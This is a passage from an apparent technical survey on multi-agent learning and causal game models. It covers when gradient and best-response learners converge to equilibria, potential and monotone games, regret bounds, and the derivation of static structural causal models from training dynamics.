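This factor is below one only if $\eta$ is below 0.4. The squared distance shrinks fastest at $\eta = 0.2$, where it falls by a fifth with every step. At $\eta = 0.4$ the agents circle the equilibrium forever. At $\eta = 1$ each agent jumps to its best response to the other's last move, and the distance doubles with every step. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the agents move to $(1, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(-1, -5)$ and $(-9, 3)$.

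If the agents have different step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, neither above 1, the condition becomes $1/\eta_1 + 1/\eta_2 > 5$, so whether one agent's step size is safe depends on the other's. For example, agent 1 can safely play full best responses ($\eta_1 = 1$) as long as $\eta_2$ stays below 0.25.

Convergence also depends on the game. Suppose both agents use $\eta = 0.3$, and an intervention strengthens the couplings to 3 and −3. The equilibrium is still unique and moves only slightly, to $(0.4, -0.2)$. But the agents now converge only if the step size is below 0.2, so agents that used to settle will spiral outwards. Solving the model for its equilibrium before and after the intervention would not reveal this change.

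If both couplings are instead 2, each agent's best response increases when the other does more. The best responses $a_1 = 1 + 2a_2$ and $a_2 = 1 + 2a_1$ again have a single solution, $(-1, -1)$. Learners that start at $(0, 0)$ always hold equal numbers, and each step multiplies $1 + a$ by $1 + \eta$, so their numbers rise without bound for any step size. Both agents earn more at every step, so they get no feedback that would lead them to reverse direction.

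Real actions usually have limits. If both numbers must lie in $[-5, 5]$, the game has three equilibria: $(-5, -5)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(5, 5)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, learners that start at $(0, 0)$ reach the upper limit after 19 steps and stay there. Learners that start at $(-2, -2)$ end at $(-5, -5)$.

The middle equilibrium can even give the wrong sign for the effect of an intervention. If a subsidy raises $u_1$ from 1 to 2, this equilibrium moves from $(-1, -1)$ down to $(-4/3, -5/3)$, which would suggest that the subsidy lowers both actions. But learners that start at $(-1.2, -1.2)$ and take small steps fall to $(-5, -5)$ without the subsidy and rise to $(5, 5)$ with it. This happens because the middle equilibrium lies on the boundary between the starting points that lead up and those that lead down, and the subsidy shifts that boundary downwards.

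Some of the model's predictions still hold. If we fix agent 1 at 0, agent 2's best response is 1, and a gradient learner reaches 1 with any step size below 2. Agent 1 no longer responds to agent 2, so agent 2 faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

### When best responses close in on an equilibrium

Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, combine games with causal models that contain cycles. They model systems such as markets and power grids that settle into equilibrium through feedback. Their first theorem gives a condition under which an equilibrium is unique and agents can find it by trial. Let $T$ be the map from everyone's current actions to everyone's best responses. It is a contraction if there is a number $q < 1$ such that

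$$\lVert T(x) - T(y) \rVert \le q\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

for all pairs of joint actions $x$ and $y$. Two different equilibria would have to be closer together than they are, so there can be only one. Each round of best responses also cuts the distance from it to at most $q$ times what it was, from every starting point. Agents that move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to their best response get there too, with $1 - \alpha(1 - q)$ in place of $q$. In the games with two numbers, a gradient step of size $\eta$ is exactly such a partial move.

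The causal graph makes the contraction condition easier to meet, because the condition only has to hold within each group of variables that all influence one another. One can then solve the groups in causal order. If agent 1 affects agent 2 but not the other way round, their interaction doesn't need to be a contraction.

When best responses are linear, we can write them as $v = Bv + u$, where the matrix $B$ contains the couplings. The contraction condition becomes $\rho(B) < 1$, where $\rho(B)$ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $B$. Uniqueness requires only the weaker condition that the determinant of $I - B$ is not zero. Both games with two numbers have a unique equilibrium, but they fail the contraction condition because their spectral radius is 2.

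Dadgostari and Nazemi's second theorem, which covers nonlinear systems, is weaker still. If the derivative matrix of the equilibrium conditions is invertible at a solution, no other solution lies immediately next to it. Others may exist further away, as $(-1, -1)$ does in the bounded game.

Dadgostari and Nazemi give the example of a power grid in which price and demand affect each other with strength $c$. The determinant is $1 + 2c$ and the spectral radius is $\sqrt{2c}$. For $c$ above one half, the equilibrium is still unique, but best-response iteration diverges. They conclude that the equilibrium law remains valid in this case. The equilibrium does solve the equations, but showing that agents reach it requires another argument.

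Such an argument often exists, because partial moves can converge where full best responses do not. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $B$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the corresponding part of the deviation by $1 - \eta + \eta\lambda$. Small enough steps shrink that part whenever the real part of $\lambda$ is below one. The table compares four linear games on these conditions.

| Game | $\det(I - B)$ | $\rho(B)$ | Largest real part | Full best responses | Small steps |
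|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplings 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | converge | converge |
| Couplings 2 and −2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | diverge | converge if $\eta < 0.4$ |
| Couplings 2 and 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 | diverge | diverge |
| Electricity market, five firms | 0.19 | 2 | 0.5 | diverge | converge if $\eta < 2/3$ |

Another of Dadgostari and Nazemi's examples is an electricity market in which five generators choose how much to produce. Each generator's best response falls by half a unit for every extra unit the others produce. Dadgostari and Nazemi solve for the new equilibrium under a carbon tax and predict that emissions fall by 22.2 per cent. This prediction depends on the generators reaching that equilibrium. If all five switched fully to their best responses to the previous round's outputs, any error in total output would double and change sign every round, until some generator hit a capacity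 limit or stopped producing. If each generator moved only halfway to its best response each round, the prediction would hold.

### Monotone games

Eigenvalues settle the matter for linear games. A more general condition is strong monotonicity. Let $G(a)$ list the slope of each agent's payoff in its own action, so that every gradient learner moves in the direction $G$ gives for it. The game is strongly monotone if, for some $m > 0$,

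$$\big(G(x) - G(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \le -m\,\lVert x - y\rVert^2$$

for all $x$ and $y$. With a single agent, this means that the payoff is strongly concave, like a hill with one top. With several agents it also limits how strongly they can push one another away from a point of rest. If, in addition, $G$ never changes faster than $L$ times the distance moved, we can expand the square after one gradient step and find that the squared distance from equilibrium is at most

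$$1 - 2m\eta + L^2\eta^2$$

times what it was. So the learners converge from every starting point if $\eta$ is below $2m/L^2$. Limits on the actions do no harm, because moving two points back into an interval never pushes them further apart. The game with couplings 2 and −2 has $m = 1$ and $L^2 = 5$, which reproduces the exact factor from above. The game with couplings 2 and 2 is not monotone: between $(-1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$, the left-hand side of the condition is 2 when it should be negative.

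In many zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, $m$ is zero. Suppose agent 1 maximises $a_1 a_2$ and agent 2 maximises $-a_1 a_2$. The equilibrium is $(0, 0)$, but each gradient step multiplies the squared distance from it by $1 + \eta^2$, so the learners spiral outwards at any step size. In the extra-gradient method, each agent makes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to step from its original position. This multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ instead, so the learners converge for every step size below 1. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several methods that provably find equilibria in zero-sum games. The causal game is the same under both algorithms, with the same graph, payoffs and best responses.

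Trained agents rarely meet the monotonicity condition, because it requires each agent's expected reward to be a concave function of its own policy parameters. This is generally false for neural network policies, even with only one agent.

### Potential games and how to recognise one

A potential game has a single function $P$ of everyone's actions such that when one agent changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as $P$ does. In a weighted potential game, the two changes only have to be proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each agent. Gradient learners in a potential game are therefore all climbing $P$, even if none of them knows that it exists. With small enough steps, $P$ can only rise, so the learners can't cycle.

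Agents with a shared reward always play a potential game, because the reward is itself the potential. In the Dec-POMDPs of Grimbly and colleagues, the potential is the expected total reward as a function of the joint policy. If the four traffic controllers in their example followed the exact gradient in small steps, the expected reward would rise until no small change in their policies could improve it. They could still settle on a poor arrangement. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each starts by choosing A nine times out of ten, gradient learning converges to both always choosing A.

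The game with couplings 2 and 2 is also a potential game, with

$$P(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + 2a_1a_2 + a_1 + a_2.$$

Without limits on the actions, the game's only equilibrium, $(-1, -1)$, is a saddle point of $P$ and the lowest point along the line $a_1 = a_2$. In the bounded game, $P$ equals −1 there, 15 at the corner $(-5, -5)$ and 35 at the corner $(5, 5)$. So the potential explains why the learners leave the middle equilibrium and why they stop at a corner. A potential guarantees that learners with bounded actions do not cycle, but not that they reach any particular equilibrium.

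Dadgostari and Nazemi show that potential structure leaves a mark on the couplings in a linear causal model. In a weighted potential game there are positive weights $w_i$ for which

$$w_i \frac{\partial G_i}{\partial a_j} = w_j \frac{\partial G_j}{\partial a_i},$$

where $G_i$ is again the slope of agent $i$'s payoff in its own action. Up to the weights, agent $i$'s incentive responds to $j$'s action just as $j$'s incentive responds to $i$'s. If every payoff is also strictly concave in the agent's own action, the coupling matrix $B$ must pass two tests:

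- If agent $i$ responds to agent $j$, then $j$ also responds to $i$, and the two couplings have the same sign.
- Around any closed loop of agents, the product of the couplings is the same in both directions. For three agents, $B_{12}B_{23}B_{31} = B_{13}B_{32}B_{21}$.

With two agents, only the first test can fail. The game with couplings 2 and −2 fails it, so it has no potential, weighted or otherwise. In a network with $E$ linked pairs, $n$ agents and $k$ separate parts, the second test requires $E - n + k$ independent equations to hold. This number is zero for a network without loops and $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ when every agent interacts with every other.

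If $B$ passes both tests, rescaling the agents' actions can make it symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. With small learning steps, each component of the deviation then shrinks or grows without rotating. Spirals like those in the game with couplings 2 and −2 cannot occur, because they require complex eigenvalues. The agents settle exactly when the largest eigenvalue is below one.

Learning can converge even when a game fails the tests. For example, three sellers in a ring might each respond with a coupling of 0.4 to the next seller and 0.2 to the previous one. Multiplying the couplings around the ring gives 0.064 in one direction and 0.008 in the other, and because these differ, the game has no potential. But the spectral radius of the coupling matrix is 0.6, which is below 1, so best responses converge from any starting point.

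In simulations, Dadgostari and Nazemi found that the two sides of the loop equations agreed to within rounding error for matrices from potential games. For random matrices that passed only the sign test, they reported a median discrepancy of 0.34 with three agents and 0.75 with four. They computed these values from known matrices. With real agents, one must first estimate the couplings, and errors in the estimates could hide a small violation or create a false one.

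### Learners that know only their own payoffs

Most games are neither monotone nor potential games, so a learning rule that converges in every game would be useful. Economists call learning dynamics uncoupled if no player's rule depends on the other players' payoff functions, as with reinforcement learners that see only their own rewards. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that for every uncoupled rule, there is a game with a unique Nash equilibrium to which the rule fails to converge. An uncoupled rule can still converge in a whole class of games, as the gradient learners above do in every strongly monotone game.

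The result also assumes that the players carry no information forward except their current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study what happens when they can. Their starting point is the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a player shifts probability towards actions that do better than its own average. If $x_k$ is the probability of action $k$ and $p_k$ is its current expected payoff, then

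$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\Big(p_k - \sum_l x_l p_l\Big).$$

In the higher-order version, the player updates an extra variable $z$ based on the payoffs it observes, and adds to $p$ a correction that depends on $z$. The correction might be a forecast of how payoffs will change. It must be zero when nothing is changing, so that the equilibria stay the same. Earlier work used a forecasting rule of this type to learn the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

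Toonsi and Shamma prove a convergence result for finite games with an equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions with positive probability. If the equilibrium is isolated, in a technical sense that holds for almost all games, then some higher-order uncoupled dynamics converge to it locally, meaning that the players have to start nearby. They extend the result to players that observe only the reward of the action they took, which is the usual situation in reinforcement learning.

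But which dynamics are stable depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games in which any higher-order dynamics that are stable around one game's fully mixed equilibrium are unstable around the other's. The games in a pair differ in which players interact with which. A causal graph contains this information, but the learners may not have it. Someone who knew the graph could in principle choose a learning rule to suit it, but the rule might stop working if the graph changed.

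Toonsi and Shamma ask whether a learner eventually plays a best response when its payoffs stop changing, which seems a minimal requirement. They link this property to the internal stability of the learner's extra variables, and show that some mixed equilibria can be learned only if these variables are unstable. A learner built to reach such an equilibrium might therefore behave badly in a simple, static environment.

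Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that uncoupled players can also find equilibria if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach such an equilibrium with probability 1. The 2003 theorem therefore does not cover agents that explore at random and remember past rounds. But the 2006 theorem does not imply that standard algorithms succeed, because it concerns procedures designed to search for equilibria.

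### A game that defeats all memoryless dynamics

Learning can fail to reach equilibrium even when the players' learning rule can use everyone's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues consider all rules under which the players' current mixed strategies determine, continuously and without randomness, how those strategies change. They prove that there is a single game in which every such rule fails to converge to the set of Nash equilibria from at least some starting points. In Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, the counterexample may differ from rule to rule.

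The precise meaning of "fails to converge" depends on the chain recurrent set of a dynamical system. A point belongs to this set if a system that starts there can return with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges must be. The set includes all rest points and cycles. Charles Conley proved that every path eventually approaches it. A rule converges in the desired sense if its chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

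The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. Some starting points must lead somewhere other than this loop, or never settle. If every starting point led to the loop, the dynamics would continuously shrink the whole space onto it. That is impossible because such shrinking preserves holes, and the loop has a hole while the space has none.

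The theorem leaves open how many starting points fail to converge. Its proof allows for a rule that fails only on a negligible set of them, which an engineer might accept. The game is also a special case, since a typical game has a finite number of isolated equilibria. For every game without such degeneracies, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge. It picks one equilibrium in advance and moves the players straight towards it, slowing down as their possible gains from deviating shrink. This is hardly learning, because somebody has to compute the equilibrium first. That problem is among the hardest in a complexity class called PPAD, and computer scientists believe that these problems have no efficient algorithm. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that any converging rule is equally hard to find.

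They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. The theorem covers a set of games with positive measure, so slightly changing the payoffs does not remove the problem. Their method works for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. However, the theorem rules out only learning rules whose chain recurrent set is the whole set of approximate equilibria. Many of these games are non-degenerate, so they still have a rule that always leads to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. The theorem does apply to players that stop whenever none of them can gain more than $\epsilon$, because they rest at every approximate equilibrium. In these games, such players must also have some other long-run behaviour.

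Learning that does not settle can follow arbitrarily complex paths, even in games with two players. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Andrade and colleagues that shows this for replicator dynamics, whose paths can include those of the chaotic Lorenz system. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. A causal model could therefore describe the agents' incentives exactly and still give no useful forecast of their policies at a particular time.

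These theorems all concern one-round games that the players repeat. In Markov games, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) found a similar problem with value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how much each state is worth. They constructed games in which the variants that existed at the time cannot find stationary equilibrium policies, meaning ones that stay the same over time. In a class of these games, value iteration instead finds a non-stationary equilibrium that they call cyclic. A causal game that gives each agent one fixed rule per state cannot represent this equilibrium, so the modeller would have to let the rules depend on time.

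### What low regret guarantees

Some guarantees do not require the learners to settle at all. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what it would have earned with the best single action, against the moves the others actually made, and what it did earn:

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff as a function of all the actions. A no-regret algorithm ensures that $R_i(T)/T$ is at most zero in the limit as $T$ grows, whatever the other agents do. If all agents use one, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions under which no agent would gain, on average, by committing to a fixed action in advance.

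This yields a complete guarantee about emergent behaviour in some games. In Mishra and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting saves a prisoner at least one year whatever the partner does, so each round of cooperation adds at least one year to the prisoner's regret relative to always defecting. If a prisoner's average regret is at most 0.05 years per round, the prisoner cooperates in at most 5 per cent of rounds. The bound holds for every algorithm with that regret, every starting point and every type of partner.

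The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so a linear programme can find the highest and lowest long-run average of any quantity $\Phi$ that depends on the joint action. But these bounds may be very wide. Suppose that two agents each get 1 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and nothing otherwise. Give the first agent a third action, A′, which counts as A but always gives it 0.1 less. Now let the pair play (A′, A) half of the time and (B, B) the other half. The first agent averages 0.95, and it would average only 0.5 if it always played A. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the first agent plays A′ half of the time and A is always better for it than A′.

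Many no-regret algorithms would abandon A′, since its total payoff falls ever further behind that of A, but low regret alone does not ensure this. The guarantee also covers only averages over time. Milionis and colleagues point out that the averages can look well-behaved while the strategies themselves diverge, cycle or behave chaotically.

Not all learners have low regret. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents often held constant prices above the one-round equilibrium. When a constant pair of prices is not a one-round equilibrium, at least one seller would have earned more by charging a different fixed price against the same rival prices, so its regret grows in proportion to time. A rule that required pricing software to have low regret would therefore exclude this form of collusion. But regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. If a lower price would make the rival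 cut its own price later, a seller can have high regret and still be right not to undercut.

### The learner as the object of study

In *The Learning Approach to Games*, İşeri and Bayraktar (2026) respond more radically to the gap between equilibrium and learning, arguing that a game's essence lies in its players and that its formal rules are secondary. They model a player as three functions: one determines what the player observes, one is a learning algorithm that updates the player's estimates from those observations, and one turns observations and estimates into behaviour. They call a behaviour recurrent if the player returns to it, or close to it, infinitely often. This describes long-run play without assuming that it converges.

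One motivating example is a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten opponents. A player that picks each move with equal probability cannot be exploited, but it is unlikely to win the tournament. To win, a player has to predict its opponents and mislead them about its own next move. In a second example, one player tries to match the other's position and the other tries to escape. No equilibrium gives either of them more than zero on average, so players who want more will keep changing their strategies. On this view, competing means trying to avoid convergence, and players whose behaviour converges are cooperating, possibly without meaning to.

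The tournament example is weaker than it looks, because a prize for finishing first gives the players different payoffs from ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so the relevant equilibrium is the tournament's. The second example is harder to dismiss, because its payoffs are the ones the players care about and the equilibrium still omits everything they do to outwit each other.

However, such a general definition of a player fits almost any learner, so by itself it excludes no behaviour and gives no guarantees. Grimbly and colleagues' rewriting of a Dec-POMDP has the same drawback. All the positive results above rely on narrower assumptions, for instance that the agents take small gradient steps in a monotone game or keep their regret low. Each result combines a condition on the payoffs or couplings, which a causal game can express, with a condition on the learning algorithm, which must come from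 outside the equilibrium model.

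## Can the learning process itself be part of the causal model?

A causal model can include the learning algorithm if it has separate variables for every step of training. It can represent cycles and path dependence, where the outcome depends on the starting point or the timing of events. But the model grows with every training step, so several researchers have tried to derive a smaller, static model from the process.

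### Training written out step by step

Let $\theta_i^t$ stand for everything that agent $i$'s algorithm carries into step $t$: its policy parameters and any stored experience or running averages. During the step, the agents act and collect experience $D^t$, and each agent then updates:

$$D^t = h(\theta_1^t, \dots, \theta_N^t, S^t, U^t), \qquad \theta_i^{t+1} = g_i(\theta_i^t, D^t, \eta_i^t, W_i^t).$$

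Here $S^t$ is the state of the environment at the start of the step, $\eta_i^t$ is the learning rate, and $U^t$ and $W_i^t$ are noise, such as random exploration. The experience $D^t$ includes the state at the start of the next step.

Each agent's new parameters depend on every agent's old parameters through the experience they share. No arrow leads back to an earlier step, so the graph has no cycle, even though the agents influence one another throughout training. We can therefore compute all the variables in order from the starting values and the noise. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) points out that a deterministic model without cycles has exactly one solution under every intervention, whereas a model with cycles may not.

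An intervention can therefore change a learning rate or a reward midway through learning. For example, in the game with couplings 2 and −2, if the agents start at $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 0.2, their squared distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.4 to about 0.043 in ten steps. If an intervention then raises the step size to 0.5, each further step multiplies the squared distance by 1.25, and after another ten steps the agents are as far from the equilibrium as they were at the start.

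Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, note that step-by-step models can represent arbitrary interventions if each state depends only on the one before. For continuous physical processes these models are approximations, and finer steps require more computation. Training algorithms already run in steps, so a step-by-step model of training can be exact.

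### Timing and chance

In the game where both couplings are 2 and both numbers must lie in $[-5, 5]$, the timing of a subsidy can decide the outcome. With a step size of 0.1 and $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, the learners' numbers rise to $(5, 5)$ if their sum is above −2 and fall to $(-5, -5)$ if it is below. A subsidy that raises $u_1$ to 2 moves this threshold to −3, so it can reverse a fall only if it starts before the sum reaches −3.

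For learners that start at $(-1.2, -1.2)$, the subsidy still changes the outcome if it starts after nine steps, but not after ten. If the subsidy runs only for the first six steps, the learners still continue to $(5, 5)$ once it ends, but five steps are not enough. An equilibrium model has the same three equilibria with or without the temporary subsidy, because the final payoffs are identical.

Now suppose each agent measures the slope of its payoff with an independent, normally distributed error of variance one at every step. About 10 per cent of runs from $(-1.2, -1.2)$ then end at or near $(5, 5)$ without the subsidy, and about 97 per cent do with a permanent subsidy. In the home-insurance study, Hammond and colleagues had to assume that all equilibria were equally likely. A model of training can instead supply the probability of each equilibrium, although these probabilities depend on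 the starting point, the step size and the noise.

All these answers come from the equations. The graph has arrows from each agent's number to both numbers at the next step, and it is the same whether the step size is 0.2 or 0.5 and whether the couplings are 2 and −2 or 2 and 2. But some of these learners settle, some spiral outwards and some run to their limits. A theorem that used only the graph would have to give the same conclusion for all of them.

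The graph limits how far an influence can spread in a given number of steps, but proving that training converges requires conditions on the dynamics, such as monotonicity. Simulation cannot replace such a proof because each run covers only one starting point and one sequence of noise.

### What a policy variable refers to

A causal game has one variable for each policy and allows cycles among these variables. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) argues that causes precede effects, so two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them refers to several points in time. For example, headaches make people take aspirin and aspirin relieves later headaches, so a month's headaches and a month's aspirin consumption can form a cycle, although a single headache and a single dose cannot.

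Reisach and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a cycle between two variables may be absent. Either one variable's latest time point precedes the other's earliest, which rules out a cycle, or the timing permits a cycle but one of the necessary effects does not exist. If agent 1 finishes training before agent 2 starts, the first reason applies, and only agent 1's policy can affect agent 2's. If they train together, a modeller who draws an acyclic graph of their policies has to show that one agent doesn't respond to the other.

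Variables that combine several time points can also be misleading. Suppose aspirin relieves headaches only early in the day, and only headaches late in the day keep people from work. Aspirin then affects the day's average headache severity, and average severity affects absence, but aspirin has no effect on absence. Similarly, a factor can affect an average over a training run, and that average can affect an outcome, without the factor affecting the outcome.

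One can remove a cycle by splitting a variable into an earlier and a later part, but this requires finer measurements and may change what the model means. The time scale also affects which causes appear. Suppose the agents in the game with couplings 2 and −2 jump to their best responses every round, and we record only every second round. Then

$$a_1^{t+2} = u_1 + 2(u_2 - 2a_1^t) = u_1 + 2u_2 - 4a_1^t.$$

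In these records, agent 1 reacts to its own earlier number and ignores agent 2, although in every single round it does the opposite.

Mooij and colleagues argue that a variable can stand for the value at which part of a system finally settles, and need not refer to a measurement at a particular time. On their view, a causal graph can describe how fixing some variables changes the final values of others. This interpretation applies to policies only if training settles.

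### Deriving a static model

Mooij and colleagues start from differential equations, which gradient learning approximates when its steps are very small. For the game with couplings 2 and −2, the equations are

$$\dot a_1 = u_1 + 2a_2 - a_1, \qquad \dot a_2 = u_2 - 2a_1 - a_2.$$

An intervention holds a variable constant from the start. To derive a variable's structural equation, we hold its causes constant, let the variable settle, and write its final value as a function of theirs. With $a_2$ held constant, $a_1$ settles at $u_1 + 2a_2$, which is agent 1's best response. So in this game, the structural equations derived from gradient learning are the best-response equations of a causal game.

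The derivation works if each variable settles at a single value whenever its causes are held constant. Mooij and colleagues prove that, in this case, intervening on the differential equations and then deriving the static model gives the same result as deriving the static model first and then intervening. If the whole system also has a unique equilibrium after the intervention and reaches it from every starting point, they can conclude that the system ends up at the static model's solution.

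Small-step learners meet both conditions with couplings 2 and −2, but only the first with couplings 2 and 2 and no limits on the actions. In the second case, each agent's action settles if the other's is held fixed, so the derivation yields two structural equations, whose solution is $(-1, -1)$. When both agents learn at once, they move away from that point, which one cannot tell from the structural equations alone.

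Some cycling systems fail even the first condition. In the zero-sum game with payoffs $a_1a_2$ and $-a_1a_2$, the learning equations are $\dot a_1 = a_2$ and $\dot a_2 = -a_1$. When both agents learn, they circle the equilibrium. But if $a_2$ stays at 1, $a_1$ grows forever, so it has no structural equation.

Mooij and colleagues give the example of rabbits and wolves whose numbers oscillate without end. They claim that holding the number of wolves constant at almost any value makes the rabbits die out. But their equation implies this only above a threshold, below which the rabbits multiply without limit.

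The static model omits the speed of learning, and very different learning processes can produce the same static model. A guarantee about training therefore needs a separate condition on the step size.

Many jointly trained agents will not meet the requirement that training always converges to the same outcome. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing agents from different training runs, most of the collusion disappeared. This suggests that the runs had settled on different conventions, even though the market and the algorithm were the same.

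Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in an appendix on multi-agent reinforcement learning. They say their models do not naturally support analysis of the learning dynamics or non-stationarity, and miss cycles in the agents' strategies.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a rationality relation could encode a gradient-based learning rule. The simplest version would accept any policy that the rule leaves unchanged. This would suit neural networks whose training stops at policies that no small change can improve. But it would also accept $(-1, -1)$ in the game with couplings 2 and 2, because gradient learners that start exactly there do not move. They also propose a "meta-game" whose strategies are whole trained policies. This could make large systems tractable, but the policies have to be trained first.

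### Trajectories as variables

Rubenstein and colleagues extend the derivation to systems that never settle into a fixed state. In their models, each variable is a trajectory over time, and a structural equation computes an effect's trajectory from those of its causes. Interventions can make a variable follow a schedule, for example by making a training opponent rotate through its strategies in a fixed order.

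The main condition is dynamic stability, which means that the system approaches the same long-run trajectory from every starting point. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a mass on a spring, subject to friction and a periodic push. The initial motion dies away, leaving an oscillation whose size and timing depend on the push and the spring but not on the starting point.

Learners can behave in the same way. In the game with couplings 2 and −2, let the subsidy be $u_1(t) = 1 + \cos(\omega t)$, where one unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps. If the subsidy changes very slowly, the agents follow the moving equilibrium, and $a_1$ swings by 0.2 and $a_2$ by 0.4 either side of their averages. At $\omega = \sqrt{3}$, which is a cycle of about 363 steps if $\eta = 0.01$, both swing by 0.5. An equilibrium model predicts swings of 0.2 and 0.4 however fast the subsidy changes.

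This oscillation has an external cause. Cycles that the learners produce by themselves violate dynamic stability. If the payoffs and the algorithm stay the same over time, a delayed copy of any possible trajectory is also possible. Dynamic stability would require the copy to converge to the original, but a cycle and a copy delayed by part of a period never converge. So when two agents chase each other in a cycle, their positions at step 10,000 still depend on where they started.

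Path dependence violates the condition too. Rubenstein and colleagues leave it to future work to allow long-run trajectories that depend on the start.

### Outcomes that depend on the start

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) studies systems whose equilibrium depends on where they begin. In its example, an enzyme binds to a substance to form a complex, which then releases a product and the enzyme. The reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so the total of free and bound enzyme stays at its initial value. This total affects where the other concentrations settle.

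Blom and colleagues prove that no SCM whose variables are the four concentrations can fully represent these outcomes. When any three concentrations are held constant at values that let the fourth settle, the fourth's structural equation must give its final value. None of the four equations contains the initial amount of enzyme. Together they have many solutions, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

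Two sellers who copy each other have the same problem. Suppose each repeatedly moves its price a small fraction of the way towards the other's. If the fractions are equal, the sum of the prices never changes, so sellers who start at 1 and 2 meet at 1.5. If the first seller's fraction is three times the second's, they meet at 1.75. The structural equations, $a_1 = a_2$ and $a_2 = a_1$, imply only that the prices end up equal.

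Blom and colleagues instead propose causal constraints models, which consist of relations between variables and specify the interventions under which each relation holds. For the sellers with equal speeds, the model would have three constraints:

- $a_1 = a_2$, from the first seller's adjustment, unless somebody fixes the first seller's price
- $a_2 = a_1$, from the second seller's adjustment, unless somebody fixes the second seller's price
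- $a_1 + a_2$ equals its starting value, unless somebody fixes either price

If a regulator fixes the first seller's price at 1.2, only the second constraint remains, and the second seller's price ends at 1.2 whatever its starting value. Blom and colleagues prove that such models can completely represent how the equilibria of a dynamical system respond to interventions. However, these models do not yet have an intuitive graphical form like that of SCMs, so an analyst cannot simply read independences off a graph.

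For agents in training, the main requirement is that learning settles from almost every starting point. Learning does settle this way in the bounded game with couplings 2 and 2, but no conserved quantity determines the outcome. The constraint therefore has to specify directly that the learners reach $(5, 5)$ if their starting numbers add up to more than −2, and $(-5, -5)$ if they add up to less. One can derive this rule by hand, but for neural networks one would usually have to find the rule by training the agents, and the constraint would then only record the result.

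The table shows which of the three derivations give the correct long-run behaviour of small-step learners.

| Learners | Long-run behaviour | Mooij and colleagues | Rubenstein and colleagues | Blom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplings 2 and −2 | One equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, with a varying subsidy | Oscillation driven from outside | No | Yes | No |
| Couplings 2 and 2, bounded | One of two corners | No | No | Yes, for almost every start |
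| Sellers who copy each other | Depends on starting prices | No | No | Yes |
| Payoffs $a_1a_2$ and $-a_1a_2$ | Endless circling | No | No | No |

Mooij et al. and Blom et al. consider only interventions that last for the whole process, so neither approach covers the six-step subsidy. All three derivations also assume that nothing random happens once the process has started. But reinforcement learners sample new experience at every step. In the noisy version of the bounded game, about one run in ten ended at the corner opposite the one expected from its starting point.

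### Optimisation inside the model

*Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) instead extends Judea Pearl's causal model, on which SCMs are based, so that it can include optimisation, equilibrium and learning. A settable system can have a countably infinite number of variables, so each step of a training process with no fixed end can have its own variable.

The modeller divides the variables into blocks and specifies how each block responds to the variables outside it. These response functions can depend on how the variables are divided. In the game with couplings 2 and −2, if each agent has its own block, agent 1's response could be $u_1 + 2a_2$. If both agents are in one block, the response gives both agents' numbers as a function of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and this function could describe where a learning algorithm takes those numbers. White and Chalak therefore do not require the system to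 have a unique fixed point.

Such a framework can easily represent jointly trained agents, even if they cycle or depend on their starting point, because it places few restrictions on the response functions. For the same reason, it does not predict where training leads. To claim that two learners end at $(5, 5)$, the modeller must either put that result into the response function of the learners' block or write out the updates step by step and analyse the dynamics.

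## What can be proved from which agents affect which?

A time-indexed graph shows which variables can affect which others, and how soon. It can rule out certain influences whatever learning algorithms the agents use. Showing that an influence is weak, or that a large group behaves predictably, also requires knowing how strongly the agents affect one another.

### Influence needs a path and time

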